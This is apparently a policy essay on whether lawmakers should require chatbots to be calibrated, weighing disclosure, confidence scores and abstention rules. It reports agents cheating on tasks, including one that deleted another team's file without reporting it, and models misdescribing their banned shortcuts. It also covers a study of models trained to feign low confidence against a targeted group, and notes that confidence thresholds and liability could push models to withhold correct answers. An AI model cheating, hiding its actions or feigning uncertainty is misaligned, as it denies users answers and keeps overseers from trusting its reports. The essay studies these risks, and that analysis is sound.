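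People could also learn from long use how reliable a confidence score is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the confidence the AI stated. A radiologist who sees biopsy results could therefore learn over a year that findings displayed with 90% confidence are right about 75% of the time. But a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash that clears up by itself never finds out whether the answer was right.

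## What a calibration mandate for general-purpose models would change

A regulator could test a chatbot's calibration by asking it thousands of questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with its accuracy, even though a patient who asks it about a rash may never learn whether it was right. Lawmakers could require companies to run such tests or to change how their models answer.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states this year. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that these laws focus on telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. A calibration rule would instead address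 how far to believe an ordinary answer. The FDA's proposed element S.3 would test this in medical devices, and the EU AI Act's accuracy duty applies to a general-purpose model only once someone builds it into a high-risk system.

A rule for the models themselves could require companies to publish calibration results by subject, supply a confidence with each answer, make the model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, or meet a calibration standard only in named uses. Any of these would be harder to enforce than a ban on a particular output, because calibration is measured over many answers and no user can prove a violation from one bad answer. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that one bill, A5090, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation, but it is hard to say what would count as a single violation of a calibration rule.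 A regulator would need to test a sample of answers. If a model stated 90% confidence in 100 answers and only 80 were right, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated model would do that badly in only about one test in 500.

### Publishing results by subject

Developers could run these tests themselves, and outside auditors could repeat some of them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's governor has signed bills on chatbots and on independent audits. Panels of experts would have to agree on the answers for medicine and law, while official records would supply the answers to questions such as when voter registration closes. The regulator could then put its own questions to the model and fine the company if its published figures were better than the regulator's results by more than chance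 could explain.

The regulator's questions would have to stay secret. The security company Gray Swan publishes a record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Models that can search the web need further precautions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test tasks by finding information they would not have had in real use.

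A company could easily meet a limit on ECE alone without improving its model, by having the model report its average accuracy in a subject as its confidence in every answer on that subject, like the constant-confidence model in the earlier example. The rule would therefore also have to require a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC. Even then, the company could fill its "medicine" test with textbook questions, or mix hard and easy questions so that overconfidence on one kind cancels underconfidence on the other.

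Published results would mostly help companies and hospitals that choose between models. A patient with chest pain will not look up an AUROC.

### A confidence with every answer

The case for telling users directly how confident a model is rests on the expectation that models will keep making errors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* argues that well-calibrated confidence is a more realistic goal than perfect answers, and finds that reasoning models give more nuanced estimates. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a way to train models for calibration, using a score that, like the Brier score, rewards honest confidence.

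The same paper warns that even well-calibrated numbers may lead people to trust a system too much. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also warns of false reassurance, especially where the test questions differ from those people ask. It concludes that confidence should trigger outside checking and not count as evidence that an answer is true.

An inspector can easily see whether a chatbot displays a confidence figure. To check whether those figures match how often the chatbot is right, fact-checkers would have to judge a random sample of real answers. This raises privacy problems and works only for claims that are clearly right or wrong, so it would not cover advice on how to end a friendship, for example.

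A company could also tune its model's confidence scores to the test. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* found that asking a model for its confidence in the same answer in equivalent ways could change the score enough to alter a threshold-based decision. A company could therefore try many wordings and keep the one that performed best on questions like the regulator's, without making the model any better at recognising its errors. Testing with fresh questions would expose some of this.

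Better confidence estimates may take more computing to produce. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some methods need the model's internal probabilities and others need many alternative answers. A company that answered every question ten times to measure how often the answers agreed would need up to ten times the computing. The paper therefore favours getting a reliable estimate from a single pass.

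### Abstention below a threshold

OpenAI's published position comes closest to this rule, though it concerns benchmarks rather than law. Kalai and colleagues describe a scoring method that puts a confidence threshold in the instructions. This method would suit a regulator because the model does not have to state a number, and the tester would only have to count the model's correct answers.

OpenAI's data suggest that a model can abstain often and lose few right answers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* reports that GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions in one test and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. GPT-5 therefore got 22% right and o4-mini 24%, so GPT-5's error rate was 49 percentage points lower and its share of right answers only two points lower. But this compares two different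 models on a single test that was very hard for both. When a model would usually answer correctly, abstention withholds far more right answers for each error it prevents.

Companies could adopt the new scoring without a law, but Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* describes a coordination problem, because the proposal would change how the field grades models, not just add another test. This is a good argument for a mandate, since a rule binding every company would reduce the ranking penalty for the first company whose model abstains more.

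A model can pass an abstention test while breaking the rule on hard questions. Suppose it answers 900 easy questions with 99% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50% accuracy. It gets 941 of the 1,000 right, which meets a 90% threshold, but it should have declined all the hard ones. The tester would have to check hard and easy questions separately. A model could also meet the threshold by declining nearly everything, so the rule would need to set a minimum share of questions to answer.

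Companies might also train models to report false uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to report low confidence for these applicants, then sends them into a long and discouraging review. The paper includes such a model, built from loan repayment data, that targets people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements.

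| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy for the targeted group | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| ECE | 0.009 | 0.029 |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the manipulation. The ECE tripled but would still pass a limit of, say, 0.05, because the affected group made up only about 2% of the data. The manipulation was much clearer in the confidence band the attack targeted, where stated confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points. A regulator would therefore have to check each band and treat underconfidence as a fault as well as overconfidence. A chatbot company could use the same method to avoid subjects that bring it complaints.

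Rabanser and colleagues also propose a way to detect it. The auditor supplies cases with known answers, and the company uses a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic technique, to show that its model's calibration error on them is below a limit. The auditor learns nothing else about the model, and the company cannot invent the confidence values. The audit works only if the cases include enough people from the targeted group. A failed audit is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

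For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop. For an image network it took 333 seconds, so an audit with 1,000 images would take almost four days. Large language models are far bigger, so for now a regulator would probably have to test them by asking questions through the ordinary interface and trusting that the company had not recognised the tester.

### Calibration only in named uses

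A narrower rule would apply only where wrong answers do serious harm and a public body has the correct answers. Election offices know their registration deadlines and medicines regulators know the approved doses, so they could write the test questions and keep them current. Where a product needs approval, the authority could withhold it until the product passed the test.

Some campaigners want more than calibration and call for what amounts to abstention on an entire subject. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, quotes its founder, Page Gardner, as saying that AI systems that cannot get simple facts straight "should not be in the business of providing them".

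Companies can most easily avoid a rule for named uses by influencing which uses it names. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules for chatbots in ways that exempt some of their key products. The 12 companion chatbot laws already differ significantly in which products they cover. If a calibration rule covered "medical chatbots", a company could avoid it by describing its product as a general assistant, even if the product still answered questions about insulin.

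Lawmakers could make a calibration mandate harder to avoid by applying it to kinds of question instead of kinds of product. Any chatbot that answered a question about voter registration, for example, would then have to meet the standard. The company would need software to recognise such questions. The software would miss some, but a tester could measure how many.

### Which harms confidence could reduce

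A confidence output can prevent harm if the model has grounds to doubt a wrong answer and the user would act differently if they knew of the doubt. Many harms people associate with AI do not meet both conditions.

| Harm | Could confidence reduce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong voting information | Yes, in part | Voters can check, but the model may not doubt an outdated page |
| Wrong advice about a medicine | Yes, in part | A doubtful patient can ask a pharmacist, but models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions |
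| A misleading account of research | Slightly | Every sentence may be true |
| A dangerous reply to someone in crisis | Hardly | The harm seldom comes from a factual error |
| Cheating by an agent | No | The agent may be right that it met its target |
| Deliberate misuse | No | The user wants the harmful output |

Voting information is one of the better candidates for a calibration mandate. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, which put questions from popular Google searches to seven AI products. In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong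 or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, while the non-profit said it got comparable results on the web. Any mandate would have to specify in advance which version of a product it covers.

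A mandate would also have to define what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in another study, by Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The two figures are not comparable, since one covers voting logistics and the other election questions more broadly. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the chatbots in the Forum AI study often gave biased or inaccurate information with a misleading air of confidence.

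A voter who sees "I'm not sure this date is current" can check it on an official website in a minute, but it is less clear that the model would give that warning when the date is wrong. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes errors in which an AI product returns the wrong year, the wrong state or an outdated source. A model that uses last cycle's page may have no sign that the date is old, and asking again may not help because repeated answers can share the same error. The published figures cover accuracy, so they do not show how many wrong answers a confidence output would have flagged.

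Cheating is different because the result may look exactly as the user asked. Gray Swan measured the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case it describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent did free the space, so it would have been right to state 99% confidence that it had done so.

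Asking the agent about its conduct is not reliable either. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them took banned shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The institute found the cheating with a separate AI monitor that read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and it warns that the monitor may have missed some cases. Monitoring addresses the problem more directly than confidence reporting does. Training probably does too, since the worst rate in Gray Swan's test is nearly 80 times the best.

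Deliberate misuse is the clearest case against relying on calibration. Someone who wants working malware is not misled by the model, and calibrated confidence would even help them by showing which parts of the code to check.

### Estimating the benefit

Three quantities give a rough estimate of the mandate's benefit. Let $h$ be the share of a model's total harm that comes from honest errors, $f$ the share of those errors that the confidence output flags, and $a$ the share of those flags that lead to a better action. If each error does equal harm, the mandate removes $h \times f \times a$ of the total harm. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, that is 14%.

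Some errors carry no flag, and people may trust these more than before because the model now seems to know its limits. If $g$ is the proportional rise in harm from unflagged errors, the net reduction is

$$B=h\,\big[\,f a-(1-f)\,g\,\big]$$

In Li and colleagues' experiment, raising the AI's stated confidence from 70% to 80% made people adopt its advice about a fifth more often, so 0.2 is a plausible value for $g$. Kim and colleagues found no sign of such an effect, which would make $g$ about zero.

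| Case | $h$ | $f$ | $a$ | $g$ | Before subtraction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 14% | 11% |
| Honest errors cause less of the harm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6% | 4% |
| The model flags fewer errors | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5% | −2.5% |
| People act on fewer flags | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 8% | 5% |
| All three are low | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 1% | −2% |
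| All three are high | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 41% | 38% |

Two of the lower values come from earlier examples. The gate at 0.9 flagged 140 of 200 errors (70%), and the gate at 0.7 flagged 50 (25%). The value of 0.23 comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people who saw impersonal hedges corrected 23% of the errors they would otherwise have accepted.

From the starting values, a rise of 0.1 in $a$ adds 3.5 percentage points to the benefit, a rise of 0.1 in $f$ adds 3.0, and a rise of 0.1 in $h$ adds 2.2, while a rise of 0.1 in $g$ subtracts 1.5. The share of harm from honest errors, $a$, changes the size of the benefit but cannot turn it into a loss, whereas the other three inputs can. $f$ affects the benefit in two ways, because a model that flags fewer errors gives people fewer warnings to act on and leaves more errors for them to trust.

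How people respond to flags, $a$, matters most and is very uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' income task, showing a well-calibrated score did not significantly improve accuracy, which suggests a value of $a$ near zero. It would be much higher for a voter who can easily check an official website. The inputs also affect one another. If a company raises the threshold to flag more errors, it will also flag more correct answers, and the resulting alert fatigue could lower $a$.

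The formula probably overstates the effect of a mandate in two ways. It counts all flags, but models already hedge some of their answers, so the mandate's effect is limited to the flags it adds. The formula also assumes that flagged errors are as harmful as the rest. If models are most overconfident about rare diseases and unusual combinations of drugs, some of the worst errors will not be flagged.

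### The cost of doubting right answers

The formula leaves out a large harm, which is that people also abandon right answers. With the same gate at 0.9, the model flags 260 right answers along with the 140 wrong ones. If it shows the flagged answers with an impersonal hedge, and people react as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, they will correct about 21 more errors and abandon about 30 more right answers. The hedges then do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times as harmful as abandoning a right one. First-person hedges did better in that experiment, so whether a rule helps could depend on the wording it prescribes.

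A rule that forces the model to abstain would withhold all 260 right answers, nearly two for every error it prevents. The loss is small if the user can easily find the answer elsewhere, as with a voting deadline, but serious for someone who has a medical question and cannot reach a doctor.

A confidence threshold would withhold more answers from some people than from others. In the voting test, 32% of Spanish answers were a refusal, an error or no answer at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A threshold could widen this gap if models report lower confidence in Spanish. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* warns against using low confidence to suppress information about underrepresented groups, who appear less often in training data. A regulator could set limits on withheld answers for each language, but would have to test each language separately.

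### Links, checks, reports and lawsuits

For some questions, a link to a reliable source may help users as much as a confidence output. Of the 1,000 voting answers in a sample like the October one, 59 could mislead a voter. A confidence output with the starting values would help with 28% of them, or about 17. A link to the state's election website under every answer would help as many voters if 28% of those given a misleading answer followed the link. The company would not need a calibrated model, and an inspector could check for the link without knowing the right answer.

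Chatbots often leave the link out. States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the chatbots sent voters to official state election sites less than half the time. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A link also helps only where an authoritative page exists, and there is none for most questions about a person's own symptoms.

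Independent checking can remove an error instead of just flagging it. For example, a chatbot could take every voter registration deadline from a table that election officials maintain. Where no such table exists, a person or a second system has to check the answers, and the model's confidence can help decide which to check first. A mandate might be most useful here, because it would give companies that build on a model reliable confidence scores, even if ordinary users never saw them.

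Incident reports can reveal harms that a calibration test does not measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and rated 3.4% of them severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people can report only what they notice. For example, a voter who misses a deadline may blame the post rather than the model. Still, an official scheme that covered wrong answers as well as misbehaviour could give a better estimate of how much harm comes from honest errors than the 0.5 guessed above.

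Legislators could also make companies pay for harm and let them choose how to prevent it. Another New Jersey bill, A5607, would treat chatbots as consumer products. Giella reports that a provider could be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill has been with the Assembly's appropriations committee since 19 October 2026. Such a law would cover cheating and dangerous replies as well as wrong answers, and each company could decide whether links, checks or confidence outputs prevented the most harm for the money. It could also push companies to refuse any question that would earn them almost nothing if a wrong answer could bring a lawsuit.
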